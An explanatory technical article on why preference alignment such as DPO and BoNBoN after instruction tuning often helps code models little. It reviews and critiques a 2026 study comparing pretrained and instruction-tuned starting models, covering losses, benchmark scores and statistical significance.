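# Why preference alignment after instruction tuning often helps code models little or makes them worse

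## What are instruction tuning, preference alignment and the two pathways?

A code model is a language model trained or used to write computer programs. It writes a program one token at a time, where a token is a word, a fragment of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token from the text so far, and the next token is sampled from those probabilities. Most code models are trained in several stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large corpus of text and source code, which produces a pretrained model, or base model. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on instructions and example answers turns it into an instruction-tuned model. Preference alignment then trains it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person, another model or an automatic test has rated one answer above the other.

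*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), a report on an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, traces the practice of doing instruction tuning first and preference alignment second back to models such as OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022. "Alignment" here means only training a model to favor better answers over worse ones. For code, the better answer may be the one that passes its tests, or the one that is safer or easier to read. *Reward-Free Code Alignment from Pretrained or Fine-Tuned LLM* (Sivapiran and Uddin, 2026) gives an example in which the better answer hashes a user's password and the worse one writes it to a text file.

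### One prompt through the stages

A user might ask a code model for a small Python function that returns the longest prefix shared by all the strings in a list. For "flower", "flow" and "flight", the function should return "fl".

A pretrained model continues text. Whether it answers the request depends on what usually follows such words in its corpus, and a sentence that asks for a function may well stand in a list of exercises, with another exercise after it. OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), contains a case of this kind. GPT-3, then the company's large pretrained model, received a question about the purpose of a list in a short Python function and continued with four multiple-choice options, A to D. The tuned model explained the list in prose, though not quite correctly. (The researchers picked the prompt to make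 the point, and GPT-3 did answer the question about half the time.)

The pretrained model does better when the prompt looks like the top of a source file, with the line `def common_prefix(words):` and a short description of the task beneath it, because the most likely continuation is then the body of the function. But the model doesn't stop at the end of the function. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) trained Codex, OpenAI's early code model, on public Python files. They had to cut off its output at markers such as the next `def` or `class` because it would otherwise go on to write more functions.

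SFT teaches the model the missing convention for answering requests. Each training example pairs a prompt with one answer to imitate. After enough examples, the model responds to the request by writing a function, perhaps with a sentence of explanation, and then stops.

Now suppose that the instruction-tuned model, sampled twice, produces this program:

```python
def common_prefix(words):
    if not words:
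        return ""
    first, last = min(words), max(words)
    for i, letter in enumerate(first):
        if letter != last[i]:
            return first[:i]
    return first
```

and a second one without the opening check for an empty list. Both return "fl" for the three words above. On an empty list the second crashes, because Python's `min` raises an error when it has nothing to compare. A test suite that includes an empty list therefore passes the first program and fails the second, and the two make a preference pair: the first is the chosen answer, the second the rejected one. An SFT record would hold the first program alone, and nothing in it would single out the check as the part that matters. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka makes the same point in general terms: a demonstration does not identify what sets it apart from another acceptable answer, while a pair at least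 states which of two is better. It still does not state why. If the chosen program is also shorter and better commented, the training signal covers all of those differences at once.

Both members of a pair can also be correct. Sivapiran and Uddin show two solutions to this same prefix problem that follow the same steps. One uses descriptive names such as `shortest_string` and puts each statement on its own line, while the other uses names of one or two letters and puts conditions and their consequences on the same line. Unit tests can't distinguish between them. Functional quality means whether code gives correct results, and non-functional quality covers readability, style, efficiency and explanation.

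### What the two losses reward

Training adjusts the model's parameters, written $\theta$, so as to lower a number called the loss. For SFT the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\pi_\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ the example answer, $\mathcal{D}$ the dataset and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over it. The term $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model assigns to the whole answer. It is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it. The logarithm turns this product into a sum with one term per token. SFT rewards only imitation of the example, so a token in a variable name has the same weight as a token in the comparison that makes the program correct.

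Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced the now widely used loss for preference pairs. Before it, the usual method was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which first fits a separate reward model to the preferences and then trains the language model to produce answers that score well on it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model. For each answer it takes the ratio $\rho(y)=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, which divides the probability under the model in training by the probability under a reference model. The loss then compares the ratios of the two answers in each pair:

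$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{pairs}}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\rho(y_w)}{\rho(y_l)}\right)\right]$$

The chosen answer is $y_w$ (for "winning") and the rejected one is $y_l$ (for "losing"). The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is normally a frozen copy of the model from the start of preference training. The logistic function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a positive constant that the developer sets.

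Each ratio $\rho$ measures how much more or less probable an answer has become since DPO training began. At the first step the model and its reference are identical, so both ratios equal 1 and every pair contributes $\log 2$, or about 0.693, to the loss, however good or bad the model is. With $\beta = 0.1$, doubling the probability of the passing program and halving that of the failing one lowers the contribution to about 0.626. Leaving the passing program's probability unchanged and cutting the failing one's to a quarter gives the same figure. DPO therefore rewards making the passing program more probable relative to the failing one, even if the passing program's own probability does not rise.

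### The reference model, beta and the order of the stages

The DPO formula follows from the RLHF objective in a few steps. RLHF looks for the model that maximises the average reward minus $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference model, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The optimum has a closed form:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

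where $\pi^*$ is the best model, $r$ is the reward and $Z(x)$ a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for $r$ gives $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Rafailov and colleagues then bring in the Bradley–Terry model, a standard account of paired comparisons, in which the probability that a judge prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$. The prompt-only term cancels in the subtraction, and what remains is the expression inside the DPO loss.

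The closed form also shows that a smaller $\beta$ lets the trained model move further from the reference. If one answer has a reward one unit higher than another, its odds against the other are $e^{1/\beta}$ times what they were in the reference model. That factor is about 2.7 when $\beta$ is 1 and about 22,000 when $\beta$ is 0.1.

DPO measures the trained model's changes relative to a reference model, so it needs a sensible reference. This is a large part of why developers do SFT first. Rafailov and colleagues assume that the answers in the pairs came from the SFT model, and they use that model as the reference. If it isn't available, they first train a reference model on the chosen answers to bring it closer to the source of the data. Sebastian Raschka adds two practical reasons for doing SFT first. An SFT model already handles the format of a conversation, so the comparisons can focus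 on finer distinctions, and its samples are plausible enough that comparing them is informative. Still, this order is a convention rather than a mathematical requirement.

Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, found that applying DPO directly to a pretrained model, without SFT, improved grade-school mathematics scores little. Meta's pretrained Llama 3.1 8B often answered with a single word or phrase. Training it on 10,000 preference examples moved it towards step-by-step reasoning but did not teach it the required format. Spending less than a tenth of the same data budget on SFT before DPO raised scores on such tests by 15 to 20%. A lower $\beta$ also helped slightly, which fits the idea that the pull towards the reference model was preserving the old answering style. Their four tasks did not include programming, so their results don't show how strong this cold-start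 problem is for code.

### BoNBoN and RLVR

BoNBoN, the other preference method that matters here, trains a model to produce in one go the kind of answer that best-of-*n* sampling would return. Best-of-*n* sampling draws *n* answers from the model, ranks them and returns the best. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) showed that this procedure wins against the original model almost as often as any method could at the same distance from it, but it requires *n* samples for every answer. For each prompt, BoNBoN takes the best and the worst of *n* samples (eight in the paper's experiments, on dialogue and summarisation) and minimises a weighted sum of two losses. The first is the ordinary SFT loss on the best sample. The second, like DPO's loss, depends on how much the model has raised the probability of the best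 sample relative to the worst, compared with the reference model. It penalises any departure from a fixed target, whereas DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap grows. SFT alone made poor use of the data. The second loss alone could lower the probabilities of both samples as long as the worst sample's fell faster, and the SFT loss counters that by keeping the best sample's probability up. Sivapiran and Uddin had no fine ranking for their functional pairs, so they picked one passing program at random as the best and one failing program as the worst.

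Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs no preference pairs. Lambert and colleagues named the method and placed it after SFT and DPO. In the loop that *ReSyn* (2026) describes, the current model generates several answers to a question, a verifier gives 1 to each correct answer and 0 to the others, and a parameter update then makes the rewarded answers more likely and the rest less likely. For code, the verifier can be a set of unit tests. Such rewards are reliable, as *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) notes, but coarse, because a program that meets most of its requirements can get the same zero as one that meets none.

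### The two pathways

Sivapiran and Uddin compared two pathways that differ only in the starting model. The pretrained-to-aligned pathway starts from the pretrained model, and the finetuned-to-aligned pathway starts from the instruction-tuned version of the same model. Both then follow the same two steps, SFT on the chosen answers alone and then DPO or BoNBoN on the resulting model.

The pathway names can mislead because they don't show every training stage. The pretrained-to-aligned pathway includes SFT but skips the developer's own instruction tuning. In the finetuned-to-aligned pathway, the model goes through SFT at least twice, first on the developer's data and then on the chosen programs. The starting model in this pathway may also have had preference training, since developers often include that stage in the versions they release as "Instruct".

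### Measures and data

Benchmarks of functional quality run the programs. The usual score, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of *k* sampled programs passes all the tests for a problem, and pass@1 is the chance for a single sample. Chen and colleagues estimate it by drawing *n* samples per problem, counting the number *c* that pass, and averaging over problems:

$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{problems}}\left[1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right]$$

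The ratio is the chance that *k* programs picked from the *n* all fail. If 3 of 10 samples pass, pass@1 is 0.30 and pass@5 is about 0.92. The gap can also be large on real benchmarks. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval problems with one sample each and 70.2% with a hundred, so it could solve many problems that it would not usually get right on the first attempt.

HumanEval consists of 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. Its successor, HumanEval+, adds about 764 tests per problem, according to *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), so it catches faulty programs that the original misses. That study computes pass@1 from one program per problem, generated with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token.

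A test suite can't check readability, so Sivapiran and Uddin measure non-functional quality with CODAL, a benchmark of 500 problems. Another language model rates each answer out of ten for instruction following, explanation, complexity and efficiency, readability, or style. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (Yin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) divides preferences differently, into those with a verifiable best answer, such as correctness and security, and those without one, such as efficiency, where a faster program may exist that nobody has found.

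Preference data also differ in who wrote the answers. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) calls data on-policy when the answers come from the model being trained or a recent checkpoint of it. Answers from another model or a person are off-policy. DPO can use either because its loss does not depend on where the answers came from, which *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) lists as one of its advantages. Mixing the two is common. For example, Lambert and colleagues pair answers from their own SFT model with answers from other models. The distinction may matter more for code than for essays if *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) is right that on-policy data helps mostly on tasks with objectively right and wrong answers.

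### The puzzle

A preference pair carries information that an example answer lacks, and standard practice is to use it on a model that has already had SFT. One would expect a good instruction-tuned code model to improve. Yet Sivapiran and Uddin found large relative gains when alignment started from pretrained models, and small gains or outright losses when it started from instruction-tuned ones, which nevertheless generally stayed ahead in absolute terms. The candidate explanations are these:

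- The instruction-tuned model has less headroom, meaning less improvement still possible on the benchmark.
- Instruction tuning has made the model harder to change.
- The preference data repeat what the model already knows, or fall below it.
- The loss can lower the probability of correct code.
- Further training causes forgetting, the loss of abilities the model had before.
- The preferences reward something other than what the benchmarks measure.

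## What did the direct comparison of the two pathways find?

Sivapiran and Uddin published the direct comparison in July 2026 at FSE, a software engineering conference. They report that alignment raised scores on functional tasks by an average of 28.8% for pretrained models and 4.9% for instruction-tuned models. These are relative gains, so a model that goes from solving 10% of the problems to solving 12% has gained 20%. The individual scores support a more modest claim than the averages suggest, because most of the pretrained models' advantage comes from one model, Llama 3. Several of the lowest pretrained scores probably reflect a fault in the test set-up, and on some benchmarks the instruction-tuned models' scores fell during the extra round of SFT, before preference training began.

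### Models, data and training

The study covers five open models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, Llama 3 8B, Code Llama 7B, and DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B and 7B. Llama 3 is a general-purpose model, and the other four specialise in code. Sivapiran and Uddin used the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of each, for ten starting points. The models date from 2023 and 2024. Sivapiran and Uddin warn that models above 70 billion parameters might respond differently.

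Sivapiran and Uddin built the preference pairs by adapting SelfCodeAlign, a pipeline in which a model writes its own training data. The pipeline starts from functions in The Stack, a large collection of public source code. The model names the programming concepts in a function, writes an instruction based on them, and then writes several answers. The pipeline runs the answers and normally keeps only those that pass, but Sivapiran and Uddin also kept non-empty failures as the rejected answers. For non-functional quality, they wrote separate prompts for each of five dimensions, such as readability and style. Each of the five models got one functional and one non-functional dataset, with between 31,330 and 72,732 pairs.

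In both pathways, SFT and the preference step ran for 120,000 steps each. Sivapiran (2026) explains this number in *Beyond Functional Correctness*, a master's thesis that contains the same study. In pilot runs, held-out loss stopped improving after about 120,000 steps while training loss kept falling, a usual sign of overfitting. The thesis equates 120,000 steps with two passes through the data, which fits a dataset of about 60,000 pairs read one at a time. The DeepSeek 1.3B datasets are half that size, so with the same batch size this model would have seen every pair about four times.

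### The benchmarks

Four benchmarks measure functional quality:

- For HumanEval+, Sivapiran and Uddin also report scores on the original HumanEval tests.
- MBPP+ has 378 short Python problems, again with scores for the original tests as well.
- EvalPerf has 118 tasks and measures the percentage of solutions that reach a reference level of efficiency.
- EvoEval has 828 problems in seven categories, which its developers made by altering existing problems so that models would be less likely to have seen them in training.

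The non-functional benchmark, CODAL, comes from *CodeUltraFeedback* (Weyssow, Kamanda and colleagues, 2024), where it is called CodeUltraFeedback-Bench. It has 100 instructions for each of the five dimensions. The judge model compares each answer with a reference answer from a strong model, writes a short rationale, and then rates the answer from 1 to 10. A model's CODAL score is its average rating. Sivapiran and Uddin used GPT-3.5 as the judge, after a pilot in which its ratings were closer to a human annotator's than those of two other models.

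### The scores

The table gives HumanEval pass@1 in percent and CODAL scores out of ten. DPO and BoNBoN both start from the SFT model in the same row.

| Starting model | HumanEval: start | SFT | DPO | BoNBoN | CODAL: start | SFT | DPO | BoNBoN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, pretrained | 72.0 | 72.6 | 73.8 | 75.0 | 1.27 | 1.34 | 1.42 | 1.47 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, instruction-tuned | 85.4 | 86.0 | 85.4 | 85.4 | 7.59 | 7.58 | 7.58 | 7.48 |
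| Llama 3 8B, pretrained | 37.2 | 47.0 | 53.0 | 51.8 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 61.0 | 57.9 | 56.1 | 54.3 | 5.42 | 5.15 | 6.53 | 6.46 |
| Code Llama 7B, pretrained | 3.0 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Code Llama 7B, instruction-tuned | 39.0 | 40.9 | 37.2 | 36.0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, pretrained | 33.5 | 34.1 | 34.1 | 36.6 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
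| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, instruction-tuned | 66.5 | 62.2 | 66.5 | 64.0 | 3.35 | 3.34 | 3.32 | 3.33 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 7B, pretrained | 46.3 | 42.7 | 43.9 | 41.5 | 1.15 | 1.29 | 1.36 | 1.47 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 7B, instruction-tuned | 72.0 | 73.8 | 73.2 | 69.5 | 6.19 | 6.26 | 6.20 | 6.22 |

Llama 3 has the sharpest contrast. Its pretrained version solved 61 of the 164 HumanEval problems at the start, 77 after SFT and 87 after DPO, a relative gain of 42%. The instruction-tuned version fell from 100 problems to 95 after SFT and 92 after DPO. Alignment narrowed the gap between the two versions from 39 problems to 5.

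The other models' scores changed much less. Instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder solved 140 problems both before and after alignment, and its pretrained version gained three problems with DPO and five with BoNBoN. The pretrained DeepSeek-Coder 7B got worse with both methods, the opposite of the main pattern.

On CODAL, the pretrained version of Code Llama made the largest relative gain of all ten starting models, 75% with BoNBoN, and the instruction-tuned version had the largest relative loss, 38%. Sivapiran and Uddin attribute the loss to a fundamental incompatibility between the model's architecture and the alignment techniques, but that can't explain why one version gained and the other lost, because both have the same architecture.

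### Relative and absolute gains

The study defines improvement as

$$\Delta_{\text{rel}} = \frac{P_{\text{final}} - P_{\text{start}}}{P_{\text{start}}} \times 100\%$$

where $P$ is a benchmark score. Dividing by the starting score makes any change look large when the starting score is small. In the thesis, Sivapiran gives a 40% loss for Code Llama as the example of "catastrophic failure" in functional alignment. It is the pretrained model's change on HumanEval with DPO, a fall from 5 problems to 3.

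CODAL's results differ depending on whether gains are measured in points or percentages. Averaged over the five models and both methods, the pretrained and instruction-tuned groups both gained 0.16 points on the ten-point scale. Averaging the relative changes instead gives +23% for the pretrained models and −3% for the instruction-tuned ones. The two measures disagree because pretrained Code Llama's rise of 0.36 points counts as 75%, while instruction-tuned Llama 3's rise of 1.11 points counts as only 20%.

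Relative change can also mislead in the other direction. On HumanEval, the pretrained models gained 2.9 percentage points on average, but their mean relative change is −1.6%, because Code Llama's losses of two or three problems count as −40% and −60% in that mean.

Sivapiran and Uddin switch from relative to absolute gains when they compare the two DeepSeek models on CODAL. They report that the 7B model improved 6.4 times as much as the 1.3B model (0.32 against 0.05), and conclude that larger models respond better to alignment. The relative gains, 28% and 26%, are almost the same.

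They defend reporting both measures with a survey of 30 practitioners, half of whom said they prioritized relative improvement and 40% absolute performance. Respondents also chose which of two outcomes they would rather put into production. The first was a 40% relative improvement in security, compliance and readability that ended at 80% overall, and the second was a 5% relative improvement that ended at 85% with standard code quality. The first got 46.7% of the votes, but it also promised better security, so respondents may have chosen it for reasons unrelated to the size of the relative gain. People who use a finished model experience only its final quality. The relative gain matters more to researchers studying what a training method does, and they still need a trustworthy starting score.

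### How much depends on Llama 3

Averaged over both methods, HumanEval scores change by +2.9 percentage points for pretrained models and −2.0 for instruction-tuned ones. Without Llama 3, the changes are −0.2 and −1.1, a difference of 0.9 points, or about one and a half of the 164 problems. MBPP results are similar, with average changes of +2.0 and −0.6 for all five models and +1.0 and −0.2 without Llama 3.

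Five models are too few for averaging to remove this variation. If we average the DPO and BoNBoN results for each model and treat that as one observation, the standard error of the average HumanEval change is about 3.3 points for the pretrained models and 1.0 for the instruction-tuned ones. Neither average change is significantly different from zero at the 5% level. Still, in every pair except DeepSeek-Coder 7B, the pretrained version gained more or lost less than its instruction-tuned counterpart.

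### Which step did the damage?

The study compares the final model with the starting model, so its "alignment" gains and losses mix the effects of SFT with those of DPO or BoNBoN. Its tables also include the scores after SFT, which makes it possible to separate the two effects. The next table gives the average change at each step, in percentage points for the functional benchmarks and in points out of ten for CODAL. The change for the preference step is averaged over DPO and BoNBoN.

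| Benchmark | Pretrained: SFT step | Pretrained: preference step | Instruction-tuned: SFT step | Instruction-tuned: preference step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | +1.1 | +1.8 | −0.6 | −1.4 |
| HumanEval+ | +2.0 | +1.6 | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| MBPP | +1.6 | +0.4 | −1.7 | +1.1 |
| MBPP+ | +1.0 | 0.0 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| EvalPerf | +0.8 | +0.4 | 0.0 | +1.3 |
| CODAL | +0.11 | +0.05 | −0.08 | +0.25 |

The preference step made instruction-tuned models worse on average on HumanEval but better on MBPP, where it helped them more than it helped the pretrained models. Their net loss on MBPP comes from the SFT step. For example, SFT lowered instruction-tuned Llama 3's MBPP score from 64.6% to 60.1%, and DPO then raised it to 63.0%.

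Part of this pattern may be models regaining what they had just lost during SFT. Sivapiran and Uddin report that only a quarter of the models that got worse during SFT recovered fully. They treat such a drop as a warning sign and recommend that developers consider stopping early when they see one. The instruction-tuned DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, one of the models that recovered fully, solved seven fewer HumanEval problems after SFT. DPO recovered all seven, and BoNBoN recovered three.

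### Could the small losses be chance?

HumanEval is small, so its scores carry a lot of sampling error. If a model solves a fraction $p$ of $N$ problems, the standard error of the score is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

With 164 problems, the standard error is 2.8 percentage points at a score of 85% and 3.8 points at 61%. It measures how much the score would vary across different sets of 164 problems of the same kind.

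Comparing two models on the same problems is more precise than comparing them on different ones, because the same problems tend to be hard for both. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) measured how much this helps across more than a hundred thousand pairs of models. As a rule of thumb, with one answer per problem, the standard error of the difference between two models is about as large as that of a single model's score. For a model that solves about half of HumanEval, a difference has to reach about 8 points to be significant at the 5% level. Averaging many answers per problem would lower this threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

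By this rule, pretrained Llama 3's gain of 15.8 points is about four standard errors and can't reasonably be chance. Instruction-tuned Llama 3's loss of 4.9 points with DPO is only 1.3 standard errors.

The rule comes from comparisons of many different models. A model and its own aligned version may agree on more problems than different models do, which would make the same loss more statistically significant. If the results for each problem are available, a paired test can show whether the loss is significant. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to evaluating programming agents, recommends McNemar's test for pass-or-fail results. The test uses only the problems that one model solved and the other failed. If alignment made no real difference, each of these problems is equally likely to have been solved by the original model or by the aligned one.

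Instruction-tuned Llama 3 had a net loss of 8 problems with DPO, and the published tables give only that total. Several combinations of losses and gains could lie behind it:

| Problems lost | Problems gained | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.039 |
| 11 | 3 | 0.057 |
| 18 | 10 | 0.19 |

The loss is significant at the 5% level only if the aligned model solved at most two problems that it had failed before alignment. Under Wang's rule, the two versions should disagree on about 39 problems, which gives a p-value of about 0.2.

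The stronger evidence for a real decline is that the instruction-tuned Llama 3 also did worse on other benchmarks. It lost 1.6 points on MBPP with DPO and 3.2 with BoNBoN, and its scores fell in most EvoEval categories. When HumanEval and MBPP are combined with equal weight, the BoNBoN loss is about 2.2 standard errors and the DPO loss about 1.4. So the model probably got worse at writing correct code, at least with BoNBoN. For the other four instruction-tuned models, no HumanEval score changed by more than 3 points in either direction, and no single change means much.

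### Scores that are too low to be true

The study gives pretrained Code Llama a HumanEval score of 3.0%, or about 5 problems solved. Meta's paper, *Code Llama* (2023), reports 33.5% for the 7B model, or about 55 problems. *The Larger the Better?* (2024) reports a separate measurement of 28.2%. Sivapiran and Uddin's scores also rise from 3.0% to 39.0% with instruction tuning, which doesn't normally make such a difference to this model. *Large Language Models for Code Summarization* (2024) lists 33.5% for the pretrained version and 34.8% for the instruction-tuned one.

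In the same study, pretrained Code Llama solved 55.6% of the short Python problems in MBPP, slightly more than its instruction-tuned version did. The pretrained model can evidently program, so its near-zero score on another set of short Python problems most likely comes from the prompt format or the way the test program extracts the code.

Small faults of this kind can lower a score substantially. In *Reproduce humaneval pass@10 and pass@100*, a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, a user trying to reproduce the published results of SantaCoder, another small code model, got a pass@100 of 19% instead of the published 49%. The user traced the problem to a newline at the end of the prompt. It is unknown whether pretrained Code Llama had the same fault, but its score should not serve as a baseline.

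The CODAL scores of the pretrained models raise a similar doubt. The lowest rating on the scale is 1, so an average below 1 is only possible if some answers count as zero. Pretrained Llama 3 averaged 0.03. Its scores on the five dimensions add up to 17 points over all 500 problems, so the judge's ratings can have counted for at most 17 answers, and at least 483 scored zero.

The low scores seem more likely to come from an evaluation that prompted these models in the wrong format, or failed to extract their answers, than from pretrained models not responding to instructions in a form that the judge can rate. SFT should have fixed the second problem, because the models imitated tens of thousands of answers to instructions, but Llama 3 scored 0.05 after SFT.

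At least one instruction-tuned model had the same trouble. Weyssow and colleagues measured Code Llama 7B Instruct on the same benchmark, also with GPT-3.5 as the judge, and got 6.00, while Sivapiran and Uddin got 0.60. Different reference answers or a different judge can't account for a tenfold difference, because the lowest score Weyssow and colleagues found for this model was 4.72, with GPT-4 as the judge and the source of the reference answers. When Weyssow and colleagues trained the model further with SFT and DPO on their own preference data, its score rose from 6.00 to 7.36, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Code Llama is incompatible with preference alignment.

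If most answers got zero, a change in the average may reflect how many answers received a rating at all. Suppose every rated answer from pretrained Code Llama got a 6. The rise in its average from 0.48 to 0.84 would then mean that the number of rated answers went from 40 to 70 out of 500. The 75% improvement could come entirely from 30 more answers in a usable format, with no change in the quality of the code.

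EvalPerf may have a milder form of the problem. Pretrained DeepSeek-Coder 7B solved 46% of HumanEval and 71% of MBPP but scored only 6.4% on EvalPerf. The instruction-tuned version scored 72.7%, and a difference in efficiency alone is unlikely to explain that gap. Three other pretrained models also scored below 7% on EvalPerf, while pretrained Qwen2.5-Coder scored 63.4%.

### Figures that do not agree

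Some of the study's summary figures conflict with each other or with its tables. According to the conclusion, alignment improved instruction-tuned models in 51% of functional cases. In Observation 7, one of the paper's numbered findings, the figures are 15.8% of cases with net improvements, 36.8% with no change and 47.4% with declines. Those percentages fit 3, 7 and 9 cases out of 19, but the tables contain many more comparisons. A count of all 120 functional-score comparisons, covering both methods and every EvoEval category, gives 38 improvements, 14 ties and 68 declines.

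The headline averages don't follow from the tables either. Sivapiran and Uddin report an average gain of 4.9% for those 120 comparisons, but the plain average of the relative changes is −2.6%. For pretrained models they report 28.8%, but the plain average is about +7%. (This leaves out four comparisons with a starting score of zero, for which relative change is undefined.) They may have averaged only some of the cases, such as the successful ones. Pretrained models still have the higher average, but the other average changes from a gain to a loss.

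Observation 14 lists the same average improvement, +42.3%, for pretrained and instruction-tuned models, even though it describes the improvement of instruction-tuned models as limited. This must be a mistake, and Sivapiran's thesis repeats it. Observation 19 lists a catastrophic failure rate of 20% for instruction-tuned models and 0% for pretrained ones, but the thesis's example of a catastrophic failure is pretrained Code Llama.

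The EvoEval table may also contain a copying error. With BoNBoN, the pretrained and the instruction-tuned Llama 3 have identical scores in five of the seven categories. Two models with different training are unlikely to have the same scores so often, and a reported gain of 94% on difficult problems is based on one of those five scores.

### Gains that hold up

Pretrained Llama 3 improved at writing correct code. It solved 16 more HumanEval problems after SFT and another 10 after DPO, a total gain far outside sampling error. It also gained 6 points on MBPP.

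The instruction-tuned version of the same model made the largest absolute gain on CODAL, from 5.42 to 6.53 with DPO. All five dimensions rose, with instruction following up most, from 3.72 to 5.39. BoNBoN produced nearly the same result, 6.46. SFT had lowered the score to 5.15, so the whole gain came from the preference step. It is unlikely to be due to chance, because even if individual ratings had a standard deviation of 3 points, the standard error of the difference between two averages of 500 ratings would be about 0.2. Some of the gain may come from fewer unrated answers, and GPT-3.5 may favor different answers than a programmer would. Still, preference alignment clearly moved this instruction-tuned model a long way in the intended direction, while its HumanEval score fell.

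Efficiency also improved, but by less. Eight of the ten aligned models that started from instruction-tuned versions scored higher on EvalPerf than before alignment; the two exceptions were both Llama 3. Instruction-tuned Code Llama gained the most, rising from 43.7% to 47.3% with DPO. Compared with the models after SFT, nine of the ten scores rose and the tenth stayed the same. Most of these gains amount to only one or two of the 118 tasks, so none would be convincing alone, but their consistency across five models makes a small real effect plausible.

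The instruction-tuned models also mostly kept their lead. On HumanEval, no pretrained model overtook its instruction-tuned counterpart after alignment, so a developer who wants the best final model would in most cases start from the instruction-tuned version. MBPP is an exception that Sivapiran and Uddin's conclusion does not mention. On that benchmark, pretrained Llama 3 reached 69.0% after alignment, compared with 64.6% for the instruction-tuned version before further training and 63.0% for that version after DPO. Pretrained Code Llama with DPO also beat its instruction-tuned counterpart, by 60.8% to 54.8%.

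### The stability-plasticity reading

Sivapiran and Uddin explain the difference between the pathways with the stability-plasticity dilemma, an idea from neuroscience and from research on networks that learn tasks in sequence. The more readily a system learns new things (plasticity), the less it tends to keep of what it has already learned (stability). In their view, pretrained models are plastic, so alignment can improve them a lot, while instruction tuning makes a model stable and leaves less room for change.

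The reading fits the average gains, but stability should also protect a model from losses, and by Sivapiran and Uddin's own count, only instruction-tuned models failed catastrophically. The instruction-tuned Llama 3 also had the largest absolute change in the CODAL table. Their clearest example of low plasticity is the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder, which went from 7.59 to 7.58 on CODAL. But that model had the highest starting score of the ten, so it may have barely changed because it had little room to improve.

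They also conclude, in Observation 20, that a model's architecture and size correlate more strongly with success than its starting point does, which counts somewhat against an explanation based on the starting point. A more serious problem is that benchmark scores are a poor measure of plasticity, because a model can change a great deal during training and still solve the same number of problems if it loses as many as it gains.

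## Do other experiments show the same pattern?

Other experiments show the same pattern only in part. Researchers have seen preference training lower instruction-tuned models' scores on code benchmarks by a few points, leave them unchanged, or raise them by as much as ten points. Most of the losses come from general-purpose recipes in which code was a small part of the preference data. The largest gains come from pairs that researchers built for programming and sorted by running tests. One group also used the same pairs to train both pretrained and instruction-tuned models. The pretrained models had much larger relative gains, as they did for Sivapiran and Uddin, but both kinds of model gained about the same number of percentage points.

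Most of this work is from 2024, and all of it uses models whose pretrained versions came out in 2023 or 2024. The work is now dated, but the pathway study used models of the same generation.

### Small losses in general-purpose recipes

Lambert and colleagues published scores for three sizes of Tülu 3 model after every stage of training. All three start from pretrained Llama 3.1 models. The code scores are pass@10, in percent.

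| Model | HumanEval: SFT | DPO | RLVR | HumanEval+: SFT | DPO | RLVR | All benchmarks: SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 86.2 | 83.9 | 83.9 | 81.4 | 78.6 | 79.2 | 60.6 | 64.7 | 65.1 |
| 70B | 92.9 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 87.3 | 88.4 | 88.0 | 72.6 | 76.2 | 76.2 |
| 405B | 95.7 | 97.2 | 95.9 | 93.3 | 93.9 | 92.9 | 77.5 | 79.6 | 80.7 |

(The last three columns average twelve benchmarks for the two smaller models and ten for the largest.)

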